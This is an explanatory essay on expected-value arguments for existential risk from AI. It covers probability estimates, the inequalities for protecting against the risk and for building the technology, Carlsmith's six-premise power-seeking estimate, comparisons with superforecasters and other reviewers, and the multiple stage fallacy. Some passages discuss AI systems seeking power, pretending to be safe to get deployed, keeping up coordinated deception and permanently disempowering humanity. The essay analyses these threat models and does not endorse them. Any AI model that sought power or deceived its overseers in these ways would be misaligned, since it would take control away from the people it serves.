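# Expected-value arguments for existential risk from AI: their structure and their sensitivity to assumptions

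## What the expected-value argument says

Some researchers believe that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could kill everyone or permanently take control of the world from people. Few claim to know that this will happen. They usually argue for acting anyway by estimating the probability of the catastrophe, multiplying it by what humanity would lose, and comparing the result with the cost of making the catastrophe less likely. If the loss is large enough, a small probability can justify a large cost.

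The mathematician Timothy Gowers gave a one-line version of the argument in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026). Gowers had agreed to advise a new Mathematical AI Safety Institute and was explaining why such work might be worth doing. If mathematicians could cut the probability that AI kills everyone by 0.1%, Gowers wrote, the expected number of lives saved would be over eight million (0.001 × 8.3 billion people = 8.3 million). This calculation requires a cut of 0.1 percentage points, such as a fall from 10% to 9.9%. A relative cut of 0.1% would reduce a 10% risk only to 9.99% and save 830,000 lives in expectation. Gowers offered the 0.1% as a supposition and did not claim that mathematicians could achieve either cut.

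### The terms in the calculation

A house fire makes a convenient small example. Suppose an owner thinks there is a 2% chance that a fire starts in the house this year. That 2% is a credence, a probability that expresses how strongly someone believes a claim. Suppose the owner also thinks that a fire, if one starts, has a 10% chance of destroying the house. That 10% is a conditional probability: the probability of one claim on the assumption that another is true. The product rule joins the two:

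P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B, given A)

The chance of losing the house is therefore 0.02 × 0.10 = 0.002, or 0.2%. The expected value of a situation is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. If the house is worth $300,000 and partial damage costs nothing, the owner's expected loss is 0.002 × $300,000 = $600 a year. A sprinkler that halves the chance of destruction is worth up to $300 a year.

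Sebastian Benthall's *The potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)* (2026) also defines risk as a product, hazard × exposure × vulnerability. In the example of a house fire, the hazard is the fire starting, the exposure is the value of the house, and the vulnerability is the chance that a fire destroys it. For AI, Benthall notes, the largest possible exposure is all human life from the catastrophe until the sun burns out.

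Arguments about AI usually have more steps than the house fire example. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith's well-known version has six premises. In 2023, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio estimated the risk at about 20% from several inputs, including a 50% chance that AI would reach human-level abilities within a decade and a more than 50% chance that AI or people would then turn the technology against humanity on a large scale. Those two multiply to more than 25%, so something else, perhaps the chance that the attack fails, must have lowered the estimate.

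The argument uses an estimate of the probability of an existential catastrophe, meaning an event that kills all humans or permanently destroys most of what humanity's future could have been worth. The Black Death killed a third of Europe, but Europe recovered, so *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) classes it as "catastrophic" rather than existential. The paper uses "catastrophic" for disasters that reach roughly a tenth of the world's population and allow recovery. A dictatorship that nobody could ever remove would count as existential even if it killed no one.

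Philosophers have not agreed on a definition of existential catastrophe. Greaves, in *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (2023), surveys the proposed definitions and discusses whether to define it as a loss of potential or a loss of expected value. The choice matters when an event leaves a very good future possible but very unlikely, because the expected value of humanity's future has then fallen sharply even though its potential is arguably intact.

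### Why P(doom) figures differ

P(doom) is a person's credence that AI will cause an existential catastrophe, usually by a stated date. Amanda Shendruk, in *Stop trusting the extinction math* (2026), objects that the number is "a hunch with a percent sign", because AI has never caused an extinction and nobody has data to calculate from. That is a fair description of where most of the figures come from, but people still have to decide whether to take precautions. Someone who refuses to pay $1 million for a precaution against a $1 billion loss is acting as if it reduces the probability of the loss by less than one in a thousand, whether or not they name a number. Shendruk's objection is stronger against conclusions that depend on the number being accurate.

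Published estimates of the probability of existential catastrophe from AI cover nearly the whole range from 0% to 100%. Grey and Segerie list the investor Marc Andreessen at 0%, the computer scientist Yann LeCun below 0.01%, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei at 10–25% and the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky above 95%. Some of that spread is real disagreement about AI, but some arises because people are answering different questions, as Isaac King complains in *Stop talking about p(doom)* (2024).

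They differ, to begin with, about the outcome. Shendruk takes "doom" to mean human extinction, and Gowers uses "x-risk" for extinction by AI and nothing else. Grey and Segerie include civilizational collapse and permanent disempowerment, the loss of human control over the future. Sienicki and Sienicki, in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), keep three endpoints apart:

- Extinction means that no humans are left alive.
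- Irreversible collapse means that people may survive but can never restore a viable civilization.
- Permanent disempowerment means that people lose meaningful influence over civilization's long-term course, and any realistic way of getting it back, possibly while staying alive and prosperous.

They argue that extinction needs a separate argument because people live in scattered places and varied circumstances, and some might adapt even to an unprecedented disaster. *Taboo P(doom)*, a post on the forum LessWrong, adds that extinction and disempowerment plausibly call for different preventive measures, and that a person's starting probabilities for the two should be quite different.

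The probability and the loss in an expected-value calculation have to describe the same event. Grey and Segerie put the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano at 46%, which was his 2023 figure for humanity irreversibly ruining its future within ten years of building powerful AI. His figure for most humans dying in the same period was 20%. Multiplying the 46% by the world's population would give 3.8 billion expected deaths, but Christiano's own view implies something nearer 1.7 billion. The mismatch matters most for people who take the broadest view of doom. *Quick polls on AGI doom*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, says that many people who give great weight to the far future would count disempowerment by AI as an existential catastrophe even if human welfare rose rapidly under it, an outcome that would register as zero loss in a count of lives lost.

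People who repeat a risk estimate can misstate its date as easily as its outcome. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at over 10%, as McGreevy reported in *Anthropic researcher says AI has over 10% chance to 'kill all humans'* (2026). A week later, Shendruk quoted Hubinger correctly but then restated the figure as a chance "by 2030". An Irish Times column, *If AI has a '10% chance' of killing us all by 2030* (2026), uses the same date in its headline. If the yearly chance is constant, 10% over ten years is about 1% a year, or about 4% by the autumn of 2030. On the same assumption, a 10% chance by then would imply about 23% over the decade.

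The economists Growiec and Prettner make a similar slip in *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025, since revised). They give the philosopher Toby Ord's one-in-six estimate as the probability of human extinction by 2100. Ord's figure, from his 2020 book *The Precipice*, is for existential catastrophe of any kind over the following hundred years.

Estimates of the risk are also hard to compare because some assume that very capable AI will arrive. Someone who gives a 50% chance to its arriving this century, and a 20% chance to catastrophe if it does, could answer either "20%" or "10%". Some people also report what their own reasoning suggests, while others adjust for the opinions of people they respect. The AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton has given more than 50% based on his own reasoning and 10–20% after taking others' opinions into account.

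### Two decisions

People use these numbers to decide whether to pay for protection and whether to build advanced AI at all, and each decision depends on a different inequality.

For protection, let p be the probability of catastrophe without some measure, q the probability with it, V the value at stake and C the cost. Pay if

(p − q) × V > C

The inequality depends on how much an action would reduce the risk, not on how high the risk is. Someone whose P(doom) is 90%, but who thinks nothing can change it, has no reason under the inequality to spend anything. If the risk is only 1% and someone knows a way to halve it, they can save 0.005 × 8.3 billion, or about 41 million, lives in expectation. V and C must be in the same unit, so anyone using the inequality has to decide what a life is worth in money and whether future generations count towards V.

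For building, let p be the probability that the attempt ends in catastrophe, S the value of success and N the value of not building. If the catastrophe is worth zero, build if

(1 − p) × S > N

which is the same as p < 1 − N/S. When success is worth twice as much as not building, any risk under 50% passes. When success is worth only a tenth more, the limit is about 9%. Here the level of risk matters directly, and it matters beside a quantity that rarely comes up in talk of P(doom): how much better the world with advanced AI would be.

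Growiec and Prettner point out that the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have mentioned risks of about 10–25% and kept building. Building satisfies the inequality if they think success is worth at least 1.11 times as much as not building (at 10%) or 1.33 times as much (at 25%). Either belief is modest for someone who expects AI to cure diseases and multiply wealth. But the inequality assumes that if one company declines to build, nobody else will. A company head who expects rivals to carry on faces the risk either way, and has to ask whether taking part lowers it.

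Not building advanced AI also carries some risk. In March 2026, users of the forecasting site Metaculus, whose figures Growiec and Prettner cite, gave a mean estimate of 5% for the probability of human extinction or near-extinction by 2100, with AI contributing about 3 percentage points. The other 2 points would remain in a world without advanced AI, so N must be lowered to account for them.

### What happens when an input changes

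Sensitivity is how much a result changes when one input changes and the others stay fixed. Gowers's example has two inputs, the reduction in probability and the number of lives. The table adds a third, an invented cost of $1 billion, and multiplies and divides each input by ten.

| Change | Expected lives saved | Cost per expected life |
|---|---|---|
| None (0.1 points, 8.3 billion lives, $1 billion) | 8.3 million | $120 |
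| Cut in probability of 1 point | 83 million | $12 |
| Cut in probability of 0.01 points | 830,000 | $1,200 |
| 83 billion lives at stake | 83 million | $12 |
| 830 million lives at stake | 830,000 | $1,200 |
| Cost of $10 billion | 8.3 million | $1,200 |
| Cost of $100 million | 8.3 million | $12 |

Every change moves the cost per life by exactly ten. When factors multiply, doubling any one of them doubles the product, and it makes no difference whether the factor was large or small to begin with. (Adding a fixed amount is another matter. In 0.9 × 0.1, ten extra points on the 0.1 double the product, while ten extra points on the 0.9 raise it by a ninth.)

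The input that deserves the most scrutiny is therefore the one that could plausibly vary the most, which the arithmetic alone cannot show. Demographers know the number of people alive to within a few percent, and an error that small won't affect any argument about AI. The cut in probability from an institute of mathematicians could be ten or a thousand times smaller than Gowers's 0.1 points. It could also be zero, or negative if the work helped somebody build dangerous AI sooner. V could be larger by similar factors if future generations are counted.

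Estimates of the probability of catastrophe vary enormously. *AI might kill everyone*, another post on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives a credence of a few percent and quotes the philosopher David Manley's estimate of about 30%. A commenter below the post guessed one in ten million for human extinction over the next ten years. The commenter started from the typical lifespan of a mammal species, about a million years, which gives one in 100,000 per decade, and then divided by a hundred. The highest and lowest of these estimates differ by a factor of three million, though part of the gap comes from comparing extinction within ten years with doom at no stated date. The room for error is also asymmetric, because a credence of 20% can rise at most fivefold, to 100%, but can fall a millionfold.

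An expected value can be very sensitive to its inputs without the decision changing. Suppose a government will pay $1 million to save a life. Gowers's cut in risk is then worth $8.3 trillion, or 8,300 times its hypothetical cost. Even if three inputs were each wrong by a factor of ten, the money would still be well spent. Four such errors, all in the same direction, would reverse the decision.

The building inequality behaves differently because it contains 1 − p rather than p. Lowering the risk from 10% to 1% raises the chance of success only from 90% to 99%, which matters little unless S and N are close. Raising the risk from 90% to 99% cuts the chance of success from 10% to 1%, so success would have to be worth a hundred times as much as not building, instead of ten times.

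## The six-premise estimate and which premise moves it most

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) split the catastrophe into six premises, gave each a credence and multiplied them to get a probability of about 5% by 2070. Carlsmith wrote the report at Open Philanthropy, a funder of work on AI risk, and called his estimate subjective and "highly-unstable". He gave numbers mostly so that people who disagreed could say which step they disagreed about. Twelve outside reviewers and later a panel of superforecasters (forecasters with unusually accurate records on short-term questions) gave their own credences for the same premises, so we can work out which premise accounts for most of the difference between their totals.

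The report covers one route to catastrophe, in which AI systems seek power over people. Carlsmith defines power as whatever helps almost any agent achieve its goals, such as money, computers, influence or not being switched off. A system whose aims differ from what its developers intended could therefore have a reason to gather power, whatever those aims are, an idea philosophers call instrumental convergence. Carlsmith thinks this separates AI from other dangerous technologies. Nuclear contamination is hard to clean up, but a capable power-seeking system would also try to stop the people cleaning up after it.

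### The six premises

All the premises concern the years up to 2070. Each credence after the first is conditional on the earlier premises being true, so multiplying the credences gives the probability that all six premises are true.

| Premise | Credence | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| Feasibility: building APS systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| Incentives: there are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
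| Alignment difficulty: systems that would not seek power are much harder to build than systems that would but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
| High-impact failure: some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
| Disempowerment: this power-seeking permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| Catastrophe: the disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

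APS stands for advanced, planning and strategically aware. An advanced system outperforms the best humans at some set of tasks that bring real power in today's world, such as scientific research, engineering, military strategy, hacking or persuasion. A planning system uses a model of the world to make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives. It is strategically aware if that model is good enough for it to predict the effects of gaining or losing power over people. The Go program AlphaGo plans, but it models only the game, so it has no strategic awareness.

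Carlsmith's 65% for feasibility came from his own forecast of AI progress, which drew on his colleagues' research. A model by Ajeya Cotra, also at Open Philanthropy, put the probability of "transformative" AI by 2070 above 65%, and Metaculus users put the probability of human–machine parity by 2040 at 54%. A 2017 survey of AI experts was less useful because their median answers for two similar-sounding milestones by 2066 ranged from 3% to over 50%, depending on the wording. Carlsmith could imagine going somewhat below 65%, but he thought a figure under 10% would be "weirdly confident".

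On incentives, he expected planning and strategic awareness to be useful for many of the jobs people want AI to do, and he thought the available training methods might produce both whether or not anyone asked for them. He assigned the remaining 20% to a world that runs on specialized systems, which do tasks like translating languages or classifying proteins without strategically aware planning.

Alignment difficulty is the most intricate premise because it compares two kinds of difficulty. A system passes Carlsmith's test if it never seeks power in unintended ways on the inputs it meets in use, even if it would be unsafe in other situations. He expected full safety to be very hard, since developers select systems by their measurable behavior and do not directly control or understand their objectives. A system might also pretend to be safe to get deployed. But he thought safety in use might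 be manageable. Training hard against visible power-seeking might help a lot, testing should expose many problems, and companies have to worry about lawsuits and regulators. He also noted that 50 years is a long time to make progress. He gave the premise a probability of 40%.

*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), a philosophical critique, objects that even a small error in a system's values counts as misalignment. A system that valued green-tea drinking slightly too much would be misaligned, but nobody would expect it to take over the world. The argument needs systems with dramatically wrong aims, and its defenders have to explain why developers would build and deploy them. Carlsmith avoids part of this objection because his premise covers only misalignment that leads to power-seeking. He still needs evidence for the premise, and in 2021 he had little except reasoning about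 how training works.

Carlsmith argued that if the dangerous systems are both useful and easier to build, somebody will probably deploy them. The less careful developers go first, and the others follow or get left behind. That was his case for putting 65% on high-impact failure. Against this, he expected smaller accidents to serve as warnings, and he noted that almost everyone involved has reason to avoid a trillion-dollar mistake. A trillion dollars, the threshold for high-impact failure, is roughly the cost of six Hurricane Katrinas and far less than the cost of Covid-19 to the United States, which was about $16 trillion by an estimate he cites.

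This premise and the one before it both depend on instrumental convergence, which philosophers dispute. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) defends a version of it: agents with most possible goals tend to seek power, at least if they choose sensible means to their ends. The paper adds that the step to catastrophic risk takes two further premises, that developers cannot reliably remove the tendency before deployment and that power-seeking by superhuman systems could do catastrophic harm. It also discusses Gallow and Thorstad, who in 2024 found convergent power-seeking unsupported but did not claim to show that it was false. Readers they persuade have reason to lower Carlsmith's 40% and 65%, perhaps by a lot, but not to zero.

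Carlsmith gave a 40% chance that a trillion-dollar disaster would grow into the disempowerment of humanity. A disaster of that size could bring recalls, new laws, international agreements or a ban. Countries have held back from technologies before, as the United States did with nuclear power after well-known accidents. But he also described several ways these responses could fail. AI could improve too quickly for anyone to learn from accidents, especially if AI systems were doing much of the development. Safe systems might cost more or do less than risky ones, which would put careful developers at a disadvantage. Some misaligned systems might also behave well for years after deployment and act against people only once other failures had weakened society.

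Carlsmith gave the last premise 95%, although he admitted that he had not thought about it very much. It would be false if the AI systems that took over went on to create a good future, perhaps because all sufficiently intelligent minds arrive at the same values. He doubted that they do, since a program built to lose at chess does not start trying to win as it gets smarter. His premise concerns only a loss of power that people did not choose, and he allowed that humanity might one day choose to share power with AI.

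### What the 5% covers

Carlsmith warned that the product is a lower bound, because AI systems could take power even if some of his premises were false. Someone might build APS systems out of curiosity, without a strong incentive, or release one by accident, and a system that fell short of the APS definition might still seek power. He would have added a percentage point or two for such cases, making the total 6% or 7%. The estimate also leaves out catastrophes that do not center on power-seeking by AI, such as people using AI to seize power. But the product is a lower bound only if the six credences are right, and if they are too high, the true figure could be well under 5%.

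Carlsmith also tried low-end and high-end values for the premises, which gave totals of about 1% and about 40%. Relatively small changes to each credence can produce that range. Six equal credences of 61% multiply to his 5.1%. Lowering each to 46% gives 1%, and raising each to 86% gives 40%. He reported that even his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and which considerations he had in mind.

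Two further doubts applied to the whole exercise. The scenario seemed to him "a very specific way things could go", and he had a general sense that detailed pictures of the future tend to be wrong. He also noticed that most of the people with whom he discussed the subject were friends and colleagues who already worried about it. He tried to allow for both in his credences, without claiming to have done it well. (He recognized, too, that multiplying many steps may bias a total downwards.)

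In May 2022, Carlsmith raised his estimate to more than 10%. His note doesn't give new credences for the premises, but his shorter version of the report, written for the Oxford University Press volume *Essays on Longtermism* (2025), calls it "more likely than not" that powerful AI agents become feasible in his lifetime, which suggests he was still far from certain of it. If his credence in feasibility was still near 65%, the product of the other five premises must have about doubled, from 7.9% to more than 15%, unless he was giving more weight to routes outside the list. In late 2025, he left Open Philanthropy to help design the character of Anthropic's models. He wrote in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* that he was substantially more worried about misalignment than the median view at his new employer.

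### The first two premises in late 2026

The 5% estimate dates from 2021, and developments in AI since then strongly support the premises on feasibility and incentives. Companies now compete to sell AI agents that plan and carry out long tasks. Those agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and AI has solved famous open problems in mathematics. It is still debatable whether any current system fully meets the APS definition, since Carlsmith wanted such a system to automate a powerful task, such as scientific research, almost completely. But the feasibility premise only requires that such systems be feasible by 2070. A credence far below 1 in either premise would be hard to defend today.

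If the first two premises are both set to 1, Carlsmith's other four numbers give 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 = 9.9%. Setting only feasibility to 1 gives 7.9%. The first two premises together cut his estimate by about half, so raising them can at most roughly double it.

The 9.9% figure holds only if Carlsmith's credences in the later premises stay the same, which is doubtful. He counted decades of possible research as a reason for optimism about alignment, and early arrival of advanced AI removes many of those years. It also leaves more time before 2070 for something to go wrong. He wrote that assuming sufficiently advanced systems would raise his numbers. Experience with real systems could lower them if the systems turned out to be easier to control than he feared.

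Raising the risk estimate from 5.1% to 9.9% has little effect on the choice between building and not building. To justify building, success would have to be worth 1.11 times as much as not building, up from 1.05. The change matters more for spending on protection, because a measure that removes a fixed share of the risk is worth nearly twice as much at the higher estimate.

### What the superforecasters thought

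Open Philanthropy paid the forecasting company Good Judgment $231,000 to have superforecasters review the report. Twenty-one of them, ten with expertise in AI, gave their credences separately in September 2022. Good Judgment then put the questions on a platform where the forecasters could challenge one another, and other superforecasters joined in. Everyone could update their forecasts one last time in May 2023. The median final forecasts were 80% for feasibility, 90% for incentives, 58% for alignment difficulty, 25% for high-impact failure, 5% for disempowerment and 40% for catastrophe.

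These six medians multiply to 0.21%, about a twenty-fifth of Carlsmith's total. The same forecasters gave a median of 1% when they estimated the overall probability directly. One person could not consistently hold all these estimates, because the first five medians imply only a 0.52% chance of disempowerment, and a catastrophe that requires disempowerment cannot be more likely than disempowerment itself.

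Part of the explanation is that multiplying the median credences for each premise does not always give the median of people's overall estimates. Suppose three people judge two premises. The first person's credences are 10% and 100%, the second's are 100% and 10%, and the third's are 10% and 10%. The median for each premise is 10%, so the product of the medians is 1%. But the three people's overall estimates are 10%, 10% and 1%, so the median overall estimate is 10%.

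Some individual forecasters were also inconsistent, or were thinking of routes to catastrophe outside the six premises. One forecaster's probabilities for the premises multiply to 0.007%, but their overall estimate was 5%. Another's multiply to 0.4%, against an overall estimate of 15%. The two methods still gave different results after discussion. Between September 2022 and May 2023, the product of the medians fell from 0.9% to 0.2%, while the median overall estimate rose from 0.3% to 1%. Carlsmith's estimate is thus about 25 times the superforecasters' final product of medians and about five times their final median overall estimate.

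The superforecasters' answers to a separate set of questions give a third estimate. They gave a 40% chance that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would arrive by 2070 and, if it did, a 6% chance that loss of control over it would lead to extinction or drastically curtail humanity's future by 2200. The two figures multiply to 2.4%. For anyone who is now sure that AGI will arrive before 2070, the estimate becomes 6% by 2200. Setting feasibility and incentives to 1 in the six-premise version raises the superforecasters' total only from 0.21% to 0.29%. The later deadline must explain some of the roughly 20-fold difference between 0.29% and 6%, but probably not all of it.

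### Dividing up the 25-fold gap

Locating the disagreement requires the estimates for each of the six premises. One way to do it is to start from Carlsmith's credences and replace them one at a time with the superforecasters' figures. Replacing his credence for disempowerment alone lowers his total from 5.1% to 0.64%. Replacing the one for high-impact failure alone causes the next largest drop, to about 2%.

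Another way is to divide the whole gap among the premises. Because the premises' probabilities are multiplied, their contributions to the gap can be added only as logarithms. In base 2, each unit is a doubling. Carlsmith's 40% for disempowerment is eight times the superforecasters' 5%, or three doublings. The whole gap is 24.6-fold, or 4.62 doublings, so disempowerment accounts for 3 ÷ 4.62 = 65% of it. The table shows this share for every premise, with a minus sign where the superforecasters were more pessimistic.

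| Premise | Carlsmith | Super-forecasters | Carlsmith's total with their figure | Gap in doublings | Share of gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feasibility | 65% | 80% | 6.3% | −0.30 | −6% |
| Incentives | 80% | 90% | 5.8% | −0.17 | −4% |
| Alignment difficulty | 40% | 58% | 7.4% | −0.54 | −12% |
| High-impact failure | 65% | 25% | 2.0% | 1.38 | 30% |
| Disempowerment | 40% | 5% | 0.64% | 3.00 | 65% |
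| Catastrophe | 95% | 40% | 2.2% | 1.25 | 27% |
| All six | 5.1% | 0.21% | 0.21% | 4.62 | 100% |

The superforecasters were not skeptical about AI progress, and they gave a higher probability than Carlsmith did to safe systems being much harder to build than dangerous ones. Multiplying their figures for the first three premises by his for the last three gives a total of 10.3%, twice his own estimate.

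The two sides also nearly agree on the probability of the trillion-dollar disaster. Multiplying the probabilities of the first four premises gives 13.5% for Carlsmith and 10.4% for the superforecasters. They disagree much more about whether such a disaster would end in existential catastrophe. Carlsmith's numbers imply a 38% chance that it would, and the superforecasters' numbers imply 2%. That 19-fold difference accounts for 92% of the gap between their final estimates, measured in doublings.

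The result also holds for the superforecasters' earlier forecasts, made in September 2022 before they had talked to one another. Their median for disempowerment was then 13.5%, and the product of their medians was about a sixth of Carlsmith's total. Disempowerment accounted for 62% of this gap, which was smaller than the gap in the final round. The superforecasters also disagreed widely among themselves on this premise, with individual answers ranging from 0% to 70%.

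The 40% for catastrophe reflects a different kind of disagreement. Whether permanent control by AI systems would be a disaster even if they ran things well is largely a question about values, and a good forecasting record does not make anyone an authority on it. Someone who counts disempowerment as a catastrophe by definition can set this premise's probability to 1 for both sides. That raises Carlsmith's total to 5.4% and the superforecasters' to 0.52%, and shrinks the gap from 25-fold to about tenfold.

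Carlsmith has moved only somewhat towards the superforecasters. Their written reviews did not change his mind much, and he was unsure how far to trust forecasters' numbers on long-range questions, where they have less of a track record. He had also already taken into account that many thoughtful people worry less than he does. These are reasonable grounds for caution, but someone could use them to justify never updating on a panel of skeptics. He concedes that if higher numbers from the superforecasters would have made him more worried, lower ones should make him less worried.

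Whether the gap matters for a decision depends on how far the benefit exceeds the cost. In Gowers's example from the first section, the benefit was 8,300 times the invented cost, and dividing it by 25 would still leave it about 330 times the cost. But a measure whose benefit is ten times its cost on Carlsmith's numbers would cost more than it is worth on the superforecasters'.

### The spread among the other reviewers

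The twelve reviewers Open Philanthropy had recruited earlier disagreed far more widely. Their overall estimates ranged from 0.00002%, from the philosopher David Thorstad, to more than 77%, from Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, with a median a little under 3%. Soares agreed that the risk was at least 5% but, in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, called that number "much too low". Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who was not one of the twelve, reported in the Alignment Newsletter that his own numbers gave 3%, close to Carlsmith's estimate, and he later thought 4% was more accurate. He was slightly more hopeful than Carlsmith about remedies.

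Ten of the twelve gave enough numbers to compare. The last column below sets feasibility and incentives to 1 and multiplies whatever is left.

| Reviewer | Feasibility | Alignment difficulty | Disempowerment | Overall estimate | First two premises set to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | 77% | 75% | 95% | 65% | 63% |
| Eli Lifland | 65% | 75% | 80% | 30% | 51% |
| Ben Levinstein | 75% | 65% | 50% | 12% | 23% |
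| Neel Nanda | 65% | 70% | 64% | 9% | 28% |
| Christian Tarsney | 55% | 50% | 50% | 3.5% | 8% |
| David Wallace | 10% | 30% | 75% | 2% | 21% |
| Anonymous reviewer | 90% | 80% | 90% | 2% | 5% |
| Leopold Aschenbrenner | 25% | 40% | 20% | 0.5% | 2.6% |
| Ben Garfinkel | 30% | 15% | 30% | 0.4% | 1.7% |
| David Thorstad | 75% | 0.1% | 0.5% | 0.00002% | 0.00015% |

(Kokotajlo's overall estimate is higher than the 44% to which his six premises multiply. Wallace gave no figure for the catastrophe premise, so his last column is a chance of disempowerment.)

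Progress in AI changes some of these positions more than it changes Carlsmith's. Wallace, a philosopher of physics, gave a total of 2%, which was low almost entirely because of his 10% credence in feasibility. Without it, his other numbers give 21%, twice Carlsmith's 9.9%. The median of the ten rises from under 3% to almost 15%. None of them has endorsed these recalculated figures. Wallace suspected that people would have to understand an AI's goals quite well before they could build APS systems, so he might now revise other premises too. Even so, the old totals partly reflect forecasts about the speed of AI progress that have not held up.

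Apart from Thorstad, everyone in the table put disempowerment at 20% or more. The superforecasters' 5% is well below that. The reviewers were not a random sample, and several work on AI risk, so this is weak evidence that the superforecasters were wrong. For Thorstad, the premise that matters most is alignment difficulty. His 0.1% is 1/400 of Carlsmith's figure and accounts for almost half the gap between their overall estimates, measured in doublings. For Aschenbrenner, feasibility mattered most, followed by disempowerment. He thought people could correct misaligned systems fairly easily unless AI improved explosively or many systems kept up a coordinated deception for a long time.

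The anonymous reviewer's estimates in the table give some reason to doubt the line between high-impact failure and disempowerment. This reviewer gave the trillion-dollar disaster only a 10% chance, expecting warning signs to prompt a response in time, but gave disempowerment 90% if the disaster happened anyway. The superforecasters gave 25% and 5% for the same two premises. Both were optimistic that people would respond, but the reviewer expected the response earlier, which lowers the first premise, while the superforecasters expected it later, which lowers the second. If the two premises are merged into one that runs from dangerous systems to the loss of control, the merged premise accounts for 95% of the gap between Carlsmith and the superforecasters.

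Soares objects to this same part of the argument because he believes that only a narrow range of ability separates a system that can do enormous damage from one that people can no longer stop. He thinks there may never be a correctable trillion-dollar disaster to learn from, and that people would respond badly if there were one. The superforecasters' 5% requires a wide range, in which AI systems can fight humanity, cause trillions of dollars in damage, and still almost always lose.

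## How the choice of steps changes the total

Dividing an argument into more steps should not change the total for a person with perfectly consistent beliefs, because the product rule is exact. If Carlsmith merged his last three premises, for instance, their credences of 65%, 40% and 95% would multiply to a single credence of 24.7%, and his total would still be 5.1%.

People give slightly wrong answers, and the errors build up with every question. Imagine someone who, after unlimited reflection, would give 95% to each of six steps, or 74% to all six together, but who is cautious and always answers ten percentage points too low. Their answers multiply to 38% if they are asked about each step separately, and to 57% if they are asked two questions that each cover three steps.

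Products also shrink quickly when every step looks likely:

| Credence in each step | 3 steps | 6 steps | 12 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 86% | 74% | 54% |
| 90% | 73% | 53% | 28% |
| 80% | 51% | 26% | 7% |
| 50% | 12.5% | 1.6% | 0.02% |

A small product can be correct. If a catastrophe requires twelve things to happen, and each has a 90% chance given the ones before it, then the chance of catastrophe is about 28%. The dispute is about whether people's estimates for the separate steps can be trusted.

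### The multiple stage fallacy

In *The multiple stage fallacy*, Yudkowsky argues that people who reach small probabilities by multiplying the probabilities of several stages make three mistakes. His main example is a forecast that the statistician Nate Silver made in August 2015. Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump had to pass to win the Republican presidential nomination, gave him a 50% chance at each, and arrived at about 2%. By the following March, Trump had passed four of the six, and prediction markets gave him a 74% chance of the nomination, whereas Silver's figures for the two remaining stages implied 25%.

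One mistake is failing to condition on the earlier steps. Anyone who had watched Trump pass four stages would have learned that he was a stronger candidate than they had thought, so a forecaster should set the credences for the last two stages as if they already knew this. Yudkowsky adds that even people who know to do this get it wrong, because they change their minds less when they imagine a surprise than when they live through one.

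Treating related steps as independent can change the total a lot. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the world is bad at handling dangerous technology. If it is, each of three steps towards disaster has a 90% chance of happening, and if not, each has a 10% chance. Considered alone, every step has a 50% chance, and multiplying those figures gives 12.5%. But once the first step has happened, the world is probably bad at handling dangerous technology, so the second step has an 82% chance. If that happens too, the third has an 89% chance. The correct total is 0.50 × 0.82 × 0.89, or about 36%.

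Another mistake is avoiding probabilities near 1. The markets' 74% required about 90% for one of Trump's last two stages and 80% for the other, figures that would have sounded overconfident to anyone who had read how often people's 90% predictions fail. But someone who refuses to go that high can push the probability of anything towards zero by adding stages, and wanting a low answer gives them a motive to do so. The remaining mistake is ignoring other routes to the same outcome. Yudkowsky doubts that this mattered much in Silver's forecast but says he has often seen it elsewhere.

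He concludes that nobody should use the method at all, but one failed forecast can't support so broad a conclusion. The wiki article *Multiple stage fallacy* is more careful, calling the fallacy "purported" and allowing that a low probability for Trump may have been reasonable in 2015. According to the article, Silver's error was more likely in his figures for the last two stages. Comparing those figures with the markets' is still a little unfair to him, because the markets had seen how Trump won the earlier stages, not just that he won them.

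Yudkowsky most harshly criticized Jeff Kaufman, who had multiplied probabilities to get a low estimate of the chance that cryonics (freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them) works. Kaufman replied that his credences were already conditional and that he had left out other routes because he thought one was far likelier than the rest. He also wanted to see how useful the method had been in other cases before anyone called it a fallacy. A commenter who partly agreed with Yudkowsky still saw a problem. Kaufman's figures implied about a 3% chance that a body would be frozen and kept frozen successfully. If that happened, one explanation would be that cryonics had become a big, successful industry, which would probably also get further with reviving people. Kaufman would have had to look for explanations like this for each of roughly 30 probabilities.

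### Soares's 77%

Soares made the same criticism of Carlsmith in 2021. He argued that people who try to look reasonably uncertain about each of n steps will end up near a total of 1 in 2ⁿ, which is about 1.5% for six steps and 12.5% for three. Carlsmith's 5% lies between the two, and Soares worried that it came mostly from the multi-step format.

Carlsmith had partly anticipated this objection. An appendix to his report has a three-step version of the argument, and Soares gave his own credences for it. The last column of the table shows each step's share of the gap between their estimates, measured in doublings, as in the comparison with the superforecasters.

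| Step | Carlsmith | Soares | Share of gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| APS systems become feasible by 2070 | 65% | 85% | 9% |
| Safe ones are much harder to build than dangerous ones that still look attractive to deploy | 35% | 95% | 35% |
| Deployed dangerous systems cause an existential catastrophe | 20% | 95% | 55% |
| All three | 4.6% | 77% | |

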